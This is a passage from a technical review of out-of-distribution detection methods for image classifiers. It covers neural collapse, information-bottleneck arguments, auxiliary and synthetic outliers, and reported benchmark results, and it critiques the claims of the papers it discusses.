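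Ando reports that the loss separated the known digits better in feature space and that this helped to identify the held-out digit. But the baseline used features learned without labels, so the labels alone might explain the improvement. Even a plain classifier trained on the same 100 samples would learn to separate the digits. A fair test would compare two versions of the method, trained with the same labels, that differ only in whether the loss includes the distance between samples.

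Ando and Yamamoto (2022) followed this with a margin-based loss in *Anomaly Detection via Few-Shot Learning on Normality*. The loss also contains distances within and between classes, and they again derive these two terms from an information-theoretic principle. They report better results than existing deep detectors on image benchmarks.

Other researchers reached much the same geometry without a bottleneck. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) places all features on a sphere of radius 1, pulls each sample towards a prototype of its class and increases the angles between prototypes. The fixed radius prevents the network from increasing the distance between classes by scaling up its features. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) returns to one sphere per known class. It adapts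 the radii during training and keeps other known classes outside each sphere.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers also develop compact classes if they train for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this neural collapse. It occurs after the network has stopped making errors on its training set, while further training continues to lower the loss. Full collapse has four properties:

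- The features of each class converge to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as far apart as possible.
- The weight vectors of the output layer align with the class means.
- The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

The arrangement of the means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires training long after the error reaches zero, but the same trends appear well before that.

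The usual measure of the first property, NC1, compares the spread within classes, Σ_W, with the spread between class means, Σ_B:

NC1 = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. Lower values mean stronger collapse. For two classes on a line with means at ±2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, NC1 is 0.25/(2 × 4) = 0.031. Moving the means to ±4 lowers it to 0.008 although the classes are no tighter. A low NC1 therefore need not mean that the features have lost within-class information.

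### Spreading one layer and collapsing the next

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) provides stronger evidence on compactness because it measures collapse and detection in the same networks. It also measures transfer, which is how useful the features are for learning new classes. Each network has an encoder, then a projector, then a classifier. The encoder should keep features varied for transfer, and the projector should collapse them for detection.

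If every class shrinks towards a single point, the differential entropy of the features falls towards minus infinity. Harun and colleagues counteract this in the last layer of the encoder with an entropy regulariser based on nearest neighbours. For a batch of N features, it adds

−(1/N) Σ_n ln min_{i≠n} ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖

to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.05. Here z̄ is the encoder's feature scaled to length 1. A feature whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away contributes 2.3 to the sum, and one whose neighbour is 0.01 away contributes 4.6, so training spreads the features out. With fixed, small noise, I(X;Z) is the feature entropy minus a constant. This regulariser therefore acts like a bottleneck's compression term with its sign reversed.

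The projector has two layers whose weights form simplex frames and stay frozen throughout training. Harun and colleagues scale its output to length 1, which further encourages collapse. They also replace batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in a batch.

They trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested on eight other image datasets. They used the energy score to detect out-of-distribution inputs. For transfer, they froze the network and trained a small classifier on its features to recognise each new dataset's classes. This measures how well new classes can be learned, whereas most joint objectives for detection and generalisation are tested on known classes under changed conditions. The table gives averages over the eight datasets, and lower is better in the last two columns.

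| Network and layer | NC1 | Transfer error (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 encoder | 2.175 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17 projector | 0.393 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18 encoder | 1.762 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet18 projector | 0.341 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny encoder | 5.769 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
| ViT-Tiny projector | 2.748 | 63.53 | 83.16 |

In all three networks, the collapsed layer was better for detection and worse for transfer. In VGG17, moving from encoder to projector lowered FPR95 by 22.5 points and raised the transfer error by 24.5. The projector computes its features from the encoder's output, so it cannot contain information about the image that the encoder lacks. Its advantage in detection must come from arranging that information in a way that suits the energy score.

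Unmodified networks had an FPR95 of 94.92% for VGG17 and 97.40% for ResNet18. A score that ignored the image would reach 95%, so much of the improvement is over baselines that performed at chance or worse. The outliers also include some familiar objects. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and the Oxford Pets photographs include Chihuahuas and boxers, both of which are ImageNet-100 classes.

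### How far collapse predicts detection

Across the layers of VGG17, NC1 correlated with detection error at 0.77 and with transfer error at −0.60. But deeper layers differ from earlier ones in much more than collapse. Harun and colleagues also changed one part of the VGG17 design at a time, which provides a more direct test. These are the results at the projector:

| Change to the full method | NC1 | FPR95 (%) |
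|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 65.10 |
| No scaling to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.93 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| One projector layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.47 |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73 |
| No entropy regulariser | 0.260 | 67.46 |
| Frozen simplex classifier | 0.088 | 69.49 |

All seven changes worsened detection. The theory predicts this for the first two, which weakened collapse, but the other five strengthened it. The single-layer projector had nearly the same NC1 as the full method, but its FPR95 was 22 points higher. The frozen classifier produced the strongest collapse, yet was 4.4 points worse than the full method. Stronger collapse therefore does not reliably improve detection, even within one architecture.

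The entropy regulariser made the encoder retain more varied features, which lowered the encoder's transfer error from 44.56% to 41.85%. It also slightly improved detection at the projector. In this design, compactness in a late layer worked best when the regulariser discouraged an earlier layer from compressing.

Making classes more compact can worsen detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a term that pulls each feature towards its class centre. The detector applied Mahalanobis distance to features from an early and a late layer. CenterLoss improved classification but lowered the detector's average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray argues that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance that the distance relies on.

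The difference is small and could be chance variation between runs, since Ray used a fixed random seed. The detector's final stage also trained on some house-number images, and others from the same dataset formed one of its three outlier sets. CenterLoss tests only half of the original idea, since it tightens classes without pushing them apart.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) proposes another way collapse could harm detection. When the features' variation is concentrated in the few directions that separate the classes, a detector may miss outliers with simple visual structure, which differ from ID data in other directions.

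Researchers disagree about what earlier work by Haas and colleagues showed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as showing that features close to collapse harm detection and that scaling them to equal length partly corrects this. Harun and colleagues cite it as showing that the scaling induces collapse and thereby improves detection. The second reading better fits the work's title, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*.

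Features that collapse on the training set may also fail to collapse on new ID images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It also reports several settings in which stronger collapse on training data accompanied worse test performance. A threshold set from tightly collapsed training features would then flag too many new ID images as OOD.

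## Keeping information that the class label does not require

In Harun and colleagues' networks, a compact late layer detected outliers best when an earlier layer kept varied features. More generally, compressing a feature to only what the class label requires may remove the property that would have identified an outlier, such as the shape of the red triangle in the first section. Two theoretical papers from 2025 argue that this loss is inevitable under certain conditions. Two earlier methods try to prevent it, one by training a second classifier on different evidence and the other by giving the network a separate feature for everything unrelated to the class.

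### Label blindness

Some outlier detectors train without class labels. They train a network on a substitute task, such as recognising which two altered images come from the same photograph, and then measure distances between features. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) examine when such a detector must fail.

One theorem gives conditions under which a feature Z contains no information about the class label, which is called label blindness. It assumes that the input X consists of two independent parts, X₁, which determines the answer Y₁ to the substitute task, and X₂, which determines the class label. Z is a deterministic function of X and is sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information in X about Y₁. If Z also minimises I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y₁) among all sufficient features, then I(X₂;Z) = 0.

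The decomposition from the first section gives a short proof. All sufficient features have the same I(Z;Y₁), so the best one has no information about the input beyond Y₁, and I(X;Z|Y₁) = 0. Since X₂ is independent of Y₁,

I(X₂;Z) ≤ I(X₂;Y₁) + I(X₂;Z|Y₁) = 0.

For example, a network can match two altered copies of a portrait by the person's identity without encoding whether the person is smiling. If the training set contains only some expressions, such a network gives a portrait with a new expression the same kind of features as the others, and a detector based on these features performs at chance.

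Ordinary benchmarks can hide this failure, because their outliers usually come from another dataset and differ in many ways besides class. Yang and colleagues therefore held out a quarter of one dataset's classes as outliers, which they call adjacent outliers. The table gives the average AUROC in % over three random splits.

| Detector | Facial expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, softmax confidence | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
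| SimCLR (matching altered copies), nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Predicting image rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion model that fills in hidden patches | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN (pretrained on captioned images), best variant on cars and food | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

Most of the label-free detectors performed close to chance. CLIPN did well on cars and food, probably because captions in its pretraining data often name car models and dishes. Those captions match facial expressions less well, since "angry" can also describe a picture of a fist. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look less alike, SimCLR detected held-out classes fairly well, so in practice a substitute task is not always independent of the labels.

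Labels thus help a detector recognise new classes that otherwise resemble the training data. But the theorem applies to any target, including the class label, and a classifier trained with labels may discard other useful information.

### Domain feature collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply the same argument to ordinary classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. They divide the input into class features, which determine the label, and independent domain features, X_d. Their theorem states that a sufficient feature Z that minimises the bottleneck objective has I(X_d;Z) = 0. They conclude that the network can no longer distinguish its own domain from others.

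This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. Suppose Z has one coordinate for the class and another that equals 1 for X-rays and 0 for all other images. Every training image is an X-ray, so the second coordinate is constant during training. It therefore has no entropy and adds nothing to I(X;Z), so Z is still optimal. Z also satisfies I(X_d;Z) = 0, yet its second coordinate would flag every handwritten digit. The theorem excludes only domain properties that vary among the training images, such as the exposure of an X-ray. The label-blindness paper has a similar gap where it extends its theorem from the whole population to a training set with missing classes. A coordinate that is constant during training could mark the classes present there without adding to I(X;Z).

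But the objective doesn't reward a network for computing such a coordinate either. It is therefore plausible that networks tend to lose domain information, but experiments are needed to measure how strong this tendency is.

Yang and colleagues used eleven datasets, including images of colon tissue, kidney tissue, playing cards, yoga poses and leaf diseases. They held out a third of the classes in each as outliers and repeated the experiment with five random splits. Other outliers came from different domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. One of their networks was DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a wide variety of images, which they fine-tuned on each training set. The table gives its FPR95 in %, averaged over ten datasets and omitting one of rock photographs, which they treat as an exception.

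| Network and score | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning, nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning, nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance | 62.5 | 18.5 |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning, energy | 65.0 | 37.3 |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours after fine-tuning | 65.2 | 3.2 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the claim, because they compare the same network and the same kind of score before and after training on a single domain. Fine-tuning improved the detection of held-out classes but made the detector accept many more images from other domains. The FPR95 of 25.4% for other domains is still lower than the 61.9% for held-out classes, but it is high for outliers as different as digits and tissue samples.

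The domain filter in the last row uses both versions of the network. It first measures an image's distance to its 50th nearest training image in the features of the original DINOv2, and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold set to accept 99% of the training images. The second detector then checks the remaining images using the features of the fine-tuned network. On the rock dataset, a filter of this kind worked poorly when the second network was a ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 52.5%. A few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, had pushed the threshold too high. Accepting 98% of the training images instead lowered the FPR95 to 27.9%.

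A feature may contain domain information even if a detector that uses it performs poorly. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates prediction error to mutual information. If ID inputs and outliers are equally common and a detector errs with probability e, its feature must contain at least 1 − H(e) bits about which group an input belongs to, where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. An 11% error rate therefore means that the feature contains at least 0.5 bits. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a high error rate gives only a low lower bound, and the feature may contain much more information than the detector uses.

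The paper's own results include such cases. With a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, the FPR95 on other domains was 70.7% for the energy score and 12.5% for the Mahalanobis distance in the same network. On kidney tissue, the figures were 79.2% and 3.8%. These networks had kept a good deal of domain information that the energy score did not use. The most quoted figure, the abstract's FPR95 of 53% for MNIST, also needs correcting. The detailed results give 38.2% for MNIST, and 53.0% is the average over all eight outlier sets for the colon classifier.

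Neither paper uses a compression term in training. Both assume that ordinary training compresses features as the bottleneck objective would. This is doubtful because I(X;Z) is often constant or infinite in a deterministic network, as discussed in the second section. The experiments support keeping information that the label does not require, but they do not show that compression removed that information.

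### A second classifier trained on other evidence

A classifier may recognise dogs by their heads alone and confidently label an outlier a dog because part of it vaguely resembles a head. In *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhao and Cao (2022) keep such a classifier fixed and train an auxiliary network to recognise the same classes from other evidence, such as a dog's body.

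Let D be the representation computed by the fixed classifier and C the one computed by the auxiliary network. The objective for C is to maximise

I(C;Y) − b I(X;C) − α I(D;C).

The first two terms form an ordinary bottleneck with β = 1/b, and the third penalises overlap between the two representations. The training procedure doesn't compute any of these quantities:

- Cross-entropy replaces I(C;Y), as in other bottleneck classifiers.
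- Nothing explicit replaces I(X;C). Zhao and Cao rely on the network's down-sampling layers to discard detail.
- A formula that modifies the auxiliary network's output replaces I(D;C).

The coefficients b and α therefore never need a value. To derive the formula, Zhao and Cao treat c, the value of C for one image, as a weighted average of many vectors z drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each vector has the weight 1 − ε z·d, where d is the fixed classifier's representation of the same image, so vectors similar to d count less. The average is

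c = μ − ε [Σd + (μ·d) μ].

Here μ is the raw output of the auxiliary network, Σ is the covariance of the fixed classifier's representations, and ε is 0.001. The softmax function turns c into class probabilities, so c acts as a set of logits.

For example, suppose there are two classes, Σ is the identity matrix, and the fixed classifier favours the first class with d = (10, 0). If the auxiliary network favours the same class, with μ = (10, 0), the formula gives c = (8.99, 0). If it favours the other class, with μ = (0, 10), the formula gives c = (−0.01, 10). The formula reduces the auxiliary network's confidence when both networks favour the same class and hardly changes it when they favour different ones. But the auxiliary network can still use the same evidence as the fixed classifier, because raising its raw output from 10 to 11.3 restores the lost confidence.

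At test time, the detector averages the two networks' class probabilities and uses the largest average as its confidence. If both networks give "dog" a probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.95. If one gives "dog" 0.95 and the other gives "bag" 0.95, the confidence is at most 0.5.

### Redundant evidence

The method assumes that the class information in an image divides into two separate parts:

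I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(C;Y).

Zhao and Cao start from the chain rule, I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(X;Y|D), and assume that the last term is positive and that C can supply it. But once the fixed classifier labels every training image correctly, D already determines the label, so the last term is zero and the equation would require C to contain no class information.

The auxiliary network nevertheless classifies almost as well as the fixed one, so each captures nearly all the class information in an image, and the equation counts that information twice. The overlap I(D;C) can't be close to zero, because two representations that both determine the label share at least the label's entropy. The fixed classifier makes some mistakes on new images, which leaves a little class information for the auxiliary network, but most of what the auxiliary network learns is redundant.

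Features that are redundant for classification can still help detect an outlier. In the example of coloured shapes, suppose that all the red shapes are rough and all the blue ones smooth. Colour and texture then each determine the class, so texture adds no class information once colour is given. For a red, smooth shape, a network that responds to colour predicts class A and a network that responds to texture predicts class B, so their average confidence drops to about 0.5. The shape breaks a pattern in the training data, that red shapes are rough, which neither network needed to predict the label. This detector would accept a red, rough triangle, because it matches both cues.

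The ideal bottleneck objective does not penalise keeping a perfectly redundant cue. In training, colour and texture together have one bit of entropy, the same as colour alone. If texture matched the class in only 90% of the images, however, keeping it alongside colour would add 0.47 bits of within-class information but no class information, so compression would favour discarding it. Most cues in photographs are imperfect, since a dog's body may be hidden or out of the frame. Compression is therefore most likely to remove the kind of extra evidence that this method depends on.

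### Results and ablations

Zhao and Cao trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, and tested them on eight sets of outliers. Compared with softmax confidence, their method raised the average AUROC from 78.7% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.2% to 76.9% on Mini-ImageNet. The best of the other post-hoc methods reached 79.9% and 75.9%. With CIFAR-100 as outliers for CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 87.0% to 89.5%.

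Two of the eight outlier sets in the averages are questionable because they consist of pet photographs or dog breeds, and cats and dogs are both CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that flags these images is responding to differences in appearance rather than to new classes.

The method should also beat an ordinary ensemble of two networks, which it becomes when ε = 0. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as ε rose from zero, although the benefit diminished above 0.01. Ordinary ensembles needed about five networks to come close to the same AUROC. These results suggest that modifying the output helps beyond adding another classifier, but they don't show that the two networks use different evidence. Heat maps of image regions suggest that they may. For a malamute, the fixed classifier responded mainly to the head and the auxiliary network to the body, but the examples were selected.

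Other ablations changed the second network. The two networks had similar detection performance when used alone, and combining them improved detection, accuracy and calibration. Replacing the covariance Σ with the identity or a random matrix kept the average AUROC between 80.7% and 81.9%. The average was 80.0% with a small fully connected second network and 82.7% with the larger DenseNet-100. A better second network improves the detector, but using different architectures can also make an ordinary ensemble more varied, so the DenseNet-100 result does not isolate the effect of the formula.

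### A separate feature for everything else

In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) want one feature to hold all the evidence for the class. They imagine an adversary who may change an image in any way that leaves enough information to recognise its class. If either colour or texture is enough to recognise the class, the adversary can remove the colour and make a feature that encodes only colour useless, but a feature that encodes both can still be used to classify the image.

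Searching through every such change is infeasible. Jeong and colleagues instead train a nuisance feature N alongside the class feature Z and maximise

I(Z;Y) − b I(X;Z) − I(N;Y) + α I(X;Z,N).

The last term requires the two features together to describe the whole image. The third term penalises class information in N, so that information should end up in Z. The compression term applies only to Z and discourages it from also encoding details unrelated to the class.

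The argument for the objective uses a lemma about a changed image that still has all its class information. According to the lemma, Z keeps this information if the image can be recovered from Z and N, N alone contains no class information, and Z and N are independent. These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose Z and N are independent fair coin flips that together make up the image, and the class depends on whether they match. All three conditions hold, but Z alone contains no information about the class. The lemma would be true if it required N to be independent of Z and the class taken together.

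Cross-entropy prevents this extreme case in training because Z has to predict the label, but a milder case remains possible. Suppose colour always matches the class and texture matches it in 90% of images, with exceptions equally common in both classes. N can encode whether an image is an exception, which is independent of the class. Combined with the colour in Z, this determines the texture. Z then needs to encode only the colour, even though the aim is to put all class evidence in Z. This matters less for outlier detection, because the information is still in N.

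### The loss and the outlier score

The training loss contains five terms:

L = cross-entropy + b · rate + α · L_rec + L_nuis + L_ind.

The first two are those of the variational bottleneck, computed for Z against a standard Gaussian. The others work as follows:

- L_rec is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(z,n)‖² / ‖x‖², where the decoder g rebuilds the image from both features. A perfect copy gives 0, and a decoder that outputs only zeros gives 1.
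- L_nuis removes class information from N. A small network learns to predict the class from N, while the encoder learns to make its predictions uniform across classes.
- L_ind makes Z and N independent. Another small network learns to distinguish pairs of features from samples of a standard Gaussian, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

Only the rate and the reconstruction error have adjustable weights. Jeong and colleagues found that the other terms could enter the loss without scaling.

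L_ind pushes all the features into a single Gaussian distribution, so the method, unlike the distance losses in the previous section, does not rely on empty space between classes. Jeong and colleagues found training unstable when they computed N from the network's final layer, because late layers may no longer contain the fine details needed to rebuild the image. Their convolutional version computes both features from the mean and variance of each channel at several depths.

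Their combined outlier score is

S(x) = 0.95 Σ_k ln p_k + ½‖n‖²,

where p_k is the probability of class k and n is the nuisance feature. The first part comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities, with its parameter set to 0.05. It depends on all the classes, not just the likeliest one. With three classes, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give −8.8, while 0.98, 0.0199 and 0.0001 give −12.5, although the softmax confidence is the same. The second part is high when n lies far from the origin. Like the rate against a standard Gaussian, it can miss an outlier encoded near the origin.

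### Detection with the nuisance feature

Jeong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN), ImageNet photographs, CIFAR-100 and celebrity portraits (CelebA). The table gives the AUROC as a percentage. "Class score" is the first part of the formula.

| Training and score | SVHN | LSUN | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
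| Cross-entropy, class score | 96 | 95 | 94 | 86 | 61 |
| Variational bottleneck, class score | 97 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 78 |
| Nuisance-extended, class score | 90 | 95 | 92 | 86 | 80 |
| Nuisance-extended, both parts | 98 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 79 |

With the class score alone, the nuisance-extended network was worse than the variational bottleneck on four of the five sets. Adding the nuisance part to the score made it the best detector for house numbers, scenes and ImageNet photographs, but did not help on CIFAR-100 or the portraits. The main gain therefore came from scoring with information unrelated to the class.

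A second benchmark, OBJECTS, also counts corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs from ImageNet-10 as ID data, although the network trains only on ordinary CIFAR-10. This penalises detectors that flag every change in appearance. Averaged over four outlier sets, the class score reached an AUROC of 77.3% with cross-entropy training, 79.9% with the variational bottleneck and 82.4% with nuisance-extended training. Adding the nuisance part raised the last figure to 87.2%. The best previous method that Jeong and colleagues cite reached 78.4%.

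Here, both the training and the additional score helped. Most of the improvement from the nuisance part came from textures, where the AUROC rose from 75.0% to 88.9%. But neither benchmark includes an ordinary classifier combined with a separately trained autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. If that combination did as well, detection would not require the two features to share one bottleneck objective.

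The method resembles Pan and colleagues' disentangled bottleneck, but the disentangled bottleneck reconstructs the image from the label and a second, nuisance feature. Its class feature therefore needs to hold only enough information to predict the label. When Jeong and colleagues swapped the disentangled bottleneck's nuisance features between CIFAR-10 images, the depicted object often changed completely, so those features still contained class information.

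Robustness results also suggest that the nuisance-extended network uses more varied evidence to identify the class. In an experiment with vision transformers, its average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 12.3%, compared with 15.2% for both the variational and disentangled bottlenecks and 16.0% for cross-entropy training.

### What the two methods keep and what they cost

Dual Representation Learning keeps additional evidence for the known classes, whereas the nuisance-extended bottleneck also keeps details unrelated to those classes. The first method suits objects that share one cue with a known class but may lack another of its cues. The second method's nuisance feature may make an image with an unusual texture easier to recognise as out-of-distribution, even if its class evidence looks familiar.

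The results partly fit this distinction. Both papers use ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as near outliers. Zhao and Cao's method improved on its softmax baseline by 2.5 points, while the nuisance-extended network only matched its baseline of 86%. Both methods improved detection of far outliers, but their test sets and training recipes differ too much for a direct comparison.

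Dual Representation Learning leaves an existing classifier unchanged, which makes it easier to add to a deployed system, but every test image must pass through two networks. The nuisance-extended bottleneck requires training a new classifier, a decoder and two adversarial networks. At test time, its score uses only the encoder and the class output.

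## Training terms that stand in for unknown outliers

The methods in the previous section keep extra information about an image but don't identify which part of it will help detect outliers. Training could select that part if its usefulness could be measured. Let O be 1 for an outlier and 0 for an ID input. A detector needs a feature Z with high I(Z;O), the information Z carries about whether an input is an outlier. But in a training set of only ID images, O is always 0, so it has no entropy and I(Z;O) is zero for every feature.

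If half the inputs were outliers, O would have one bit of entropy, and a feature that perfectly separated outliers from the other inputs would contain that full bit of information about O. So training needs outliers or substitutes for them.

### Outlier exposure

The simplest source is another dataset. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, the network trains on ID images with their labels and on auxiliary outliers without any. The loss is

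cross-entropy on ID images + λ · average over auxiliary outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k].

The second term is lowest when the network gives all K classes the same probability. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30 nats. If the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.99 for one class and spreads the rest evenly, the term rises to 6.12 nats. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on the auxiliary outliers, which makes softmax confidence a better score for detecting inputs that resemble them.

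Auxiliary outliers may not resemble the outliers that the network meets after training. Suppose green squares and green circles are added as auxiliary outliers to the coloured shapes from the first section. A network that encodes only colour can give these a uniform output and reach the minimum of both terms, but it still accepts a red triangle as a member of class A. Gao, He and Pu (2024) write in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* that methods with auxiliary outliers detect better than methods without them, but that collecting representative outliers is among the main challenges.

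### Two propositions about classification training

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretical View for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider the case where real outliers are unavailable and the network has to learn its features by classifying ID data. They argue, in two propositions, that this substitute task harms detection by making the network over-confident on the known classes and by compressing information relevant to detection. Their method, OOD Entropy Regularization (OER), has a countermeasure for each problem.

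The over-confidence comes from the form of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a gap g between the correct logit and the other one, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which falls from 0.127 nats at g = 2 to 0.00005 at g = 10 and keeps falling as g grows. If every training image has one definite label and the network classifies them all correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. No finite set of weights is then optimal, and further training pushes the confidence towards 1.

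When outliers activate the same directions in feature space as known classes, larger weights raise confidence on both, which makes the outliers harder to detect.

Suppose compression leaves a feature with only the class that the network assigns to an input. The feature can then help detect outliers only if the network assigns them to classes in different proportions from ID inputs. If the network splits both groups evenly between classes A and B, I(Z;O) is zero and the AUROC is 50%. If it puts every outlier in class A but still splits ID inputs evenly, and outliers make up half of the inputs, the feature holds 0.31 bits about O, and the best possible AUROC is only 75%.

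This argument applies only if training has compressed the feature. Hu and colleagues conclude that optimising the classification objective could inevitably cause this compression, but that is too strong for cross-entropy alone. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST without a compression term, and it kept far more information than it needed to predict the label.

### Temperature and potential outliers

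Hu and colleagues use a temperature coefficient to reduce the model's confidence. In a two-class problem, dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 shrinks the gap between them from 10 to 2, which lowers the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.88.

A temperature has different effects during and after training. If it is part of the training loss, the network can compensate by making its logits five times larger, and the loss still has no finite minimum, so the temperature mainly changes how fast confidence grows. A temperature applied after training leaves the predicted class unchanged, but with more than two classes it can change how inputs rank by softmax score, as it did in the first variational experiment.

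The other countermeasure increases the mutual information between the feature and potential outliers, which stand in for the outliers the network might receive. This directly counteracts compression, because the feature can carry information about these inputs only if it retains some of what distinguishes them.

However, a term that raises I(Z;U), the information the feature Z carries about an outlier U, helps detection only if the added information also separates outliers from ID inputs. Suppose U is equally likely to be either of two potential outliers. If the network encodes one like class A and the other like class B, Z identifies U exactly, so I(Z;U) is one bit, but a detector using Z cannot distinguish either outlier from ID data. If the network instead encodes both at a third point, away from the two classes, I(Z;U) is zero and detection is perfect. Raising I(Z;U) does not guarantee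 that outliers will be separated from ID inputs, though features that keep more detail give a detector more information to use.

Hu and colleagues report that OER consistently improves detection without lowering classification accuracy. ID data and outliers are also easier to separate in their t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional features on a plane. These plots are weak evidence, since t-SNE does not preserve distances between distant groups. The improvement from OER as a whole does not show that the information term is responsible, because changing the temperature can alter detection without adding information to the feature.

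### Outliers made from features

Gao and colleagues generate their own outliers. Their method, Outlier Aware Learning, uses two networks: a teacher, which is a large vision transformer that already classifies the ID data well, and a student, usually a ResNet-18, which becomes the detector. It creates the outliers in five steps:

1. Compute the teacher's feature for each training image, scale it to length 1 and measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
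2. Select the features with the largest distances as boundary points of the ID data.
3. For each class, multiply the boundary points by the length of the text embedding of the class name, and sample random points from a Gaussian around each result.
4. Keep the samples that lie farthest from the ID features, again by nearest-neighbour distance.
5. Feed these samples to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in place of a text prompt, and stop before it produces the final image.

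The nearest-neighbour search does not assume that each class is Gaussian in feature space, unlike VOS, an earlier method that fits a Gaussian to each class and samples from its low-density edge.

Stable Diffusion generates a compressed version of an image, the latent, before decoding it into pixels. Gao and colleagues average the latent over its channels and rows, which leaves one number per column. A latent with 4 channels, 64 rows and 64 columns becomes a vector of 64 numbers, so most of the generated picture is lost.

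The procedure took less time than Dream-OOD, which generates full images as outliers. Making 300 latents took half an hour and training the student took 8.7 hours, while Dream-OOD reports about 27 hours, including 10.1 hours to generate 100,000 images.

A drawback of using synthetic vectors in Outlier Aware Learning is that the student never processes an outlier image. Small alignment networks map the vectors into the student's feature space, whereas in outlier exposure the network processes outlier images and training corrects its output. The outlier terms in Outlier Aware Learning can change the features of ID images, but they don't directly constrain what the student computes from an unfamiliar image.

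### Independence and distance

L_MI, the term meant to separate the two groups, applies the CLUB estimate from the second section to an ID feature f and an aligned outlier vector u.

The total loss includes this term twice, with a weight of 0.1 for the outliers sampled in feature space and 0.2 for those from Stable Diffusion. The term is guaranteed to be an upper bound on I(f;u) only when it is computed with the true conditional density p(f|u), which is unknown for a student's features.

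Minimising mutual information does not necessarily push the two groups apart, although Gao and colleagues treat it as a measure of how close they are. Low mutual information means the groups are nearly independent, which they can be at any distance. If f and u are separate coin flips, each with the value 0 or 1, their mutual information is zero even though the two groups occupy exactly the same points. If u instead always equals f + 100, the groups are far apart, but each value determines the other, so the mutual information is one bit. Adding a constant to every outlier vector never changes L_MI when p(f|u) is exact, since the density shifts with the vectors.

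Mutual information also depends on how ID features are paired with outliers. If the pairs are random, f and u are independent and the true L_MI is zero whatever the student does. If each ID feature is paired with an outlier generated for the same class, the pairs share class information, and the student can lower L_MI by removing that information from its features, which would work against the cross-entropy. If the alignment networks train on the same loss as the student, they can also make the mutual information zero by mapping all outliers to a single vector.

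An approximate density might still produce gradients that move the groups apart. Whether the term improves detection is therefore a question for experiments.

### Distillation and the ablation

Training with synthetic outliers can reduce classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, VOS lowered it from 76.22% to 74.04%. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network on ID images only. One KL divergence, with a weight of 4, compares the two networks' class probabilities, and another, with a weight of 8, compares their features after alignment.

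The ablation separates these components on CIFAR-100. All rows use the energy score, and results are averaged over six outlier sets. The experiments build on OpenOOD's code, so "FPR at 95%" may follow OpenOOD's convention, which does not affect AUROC.

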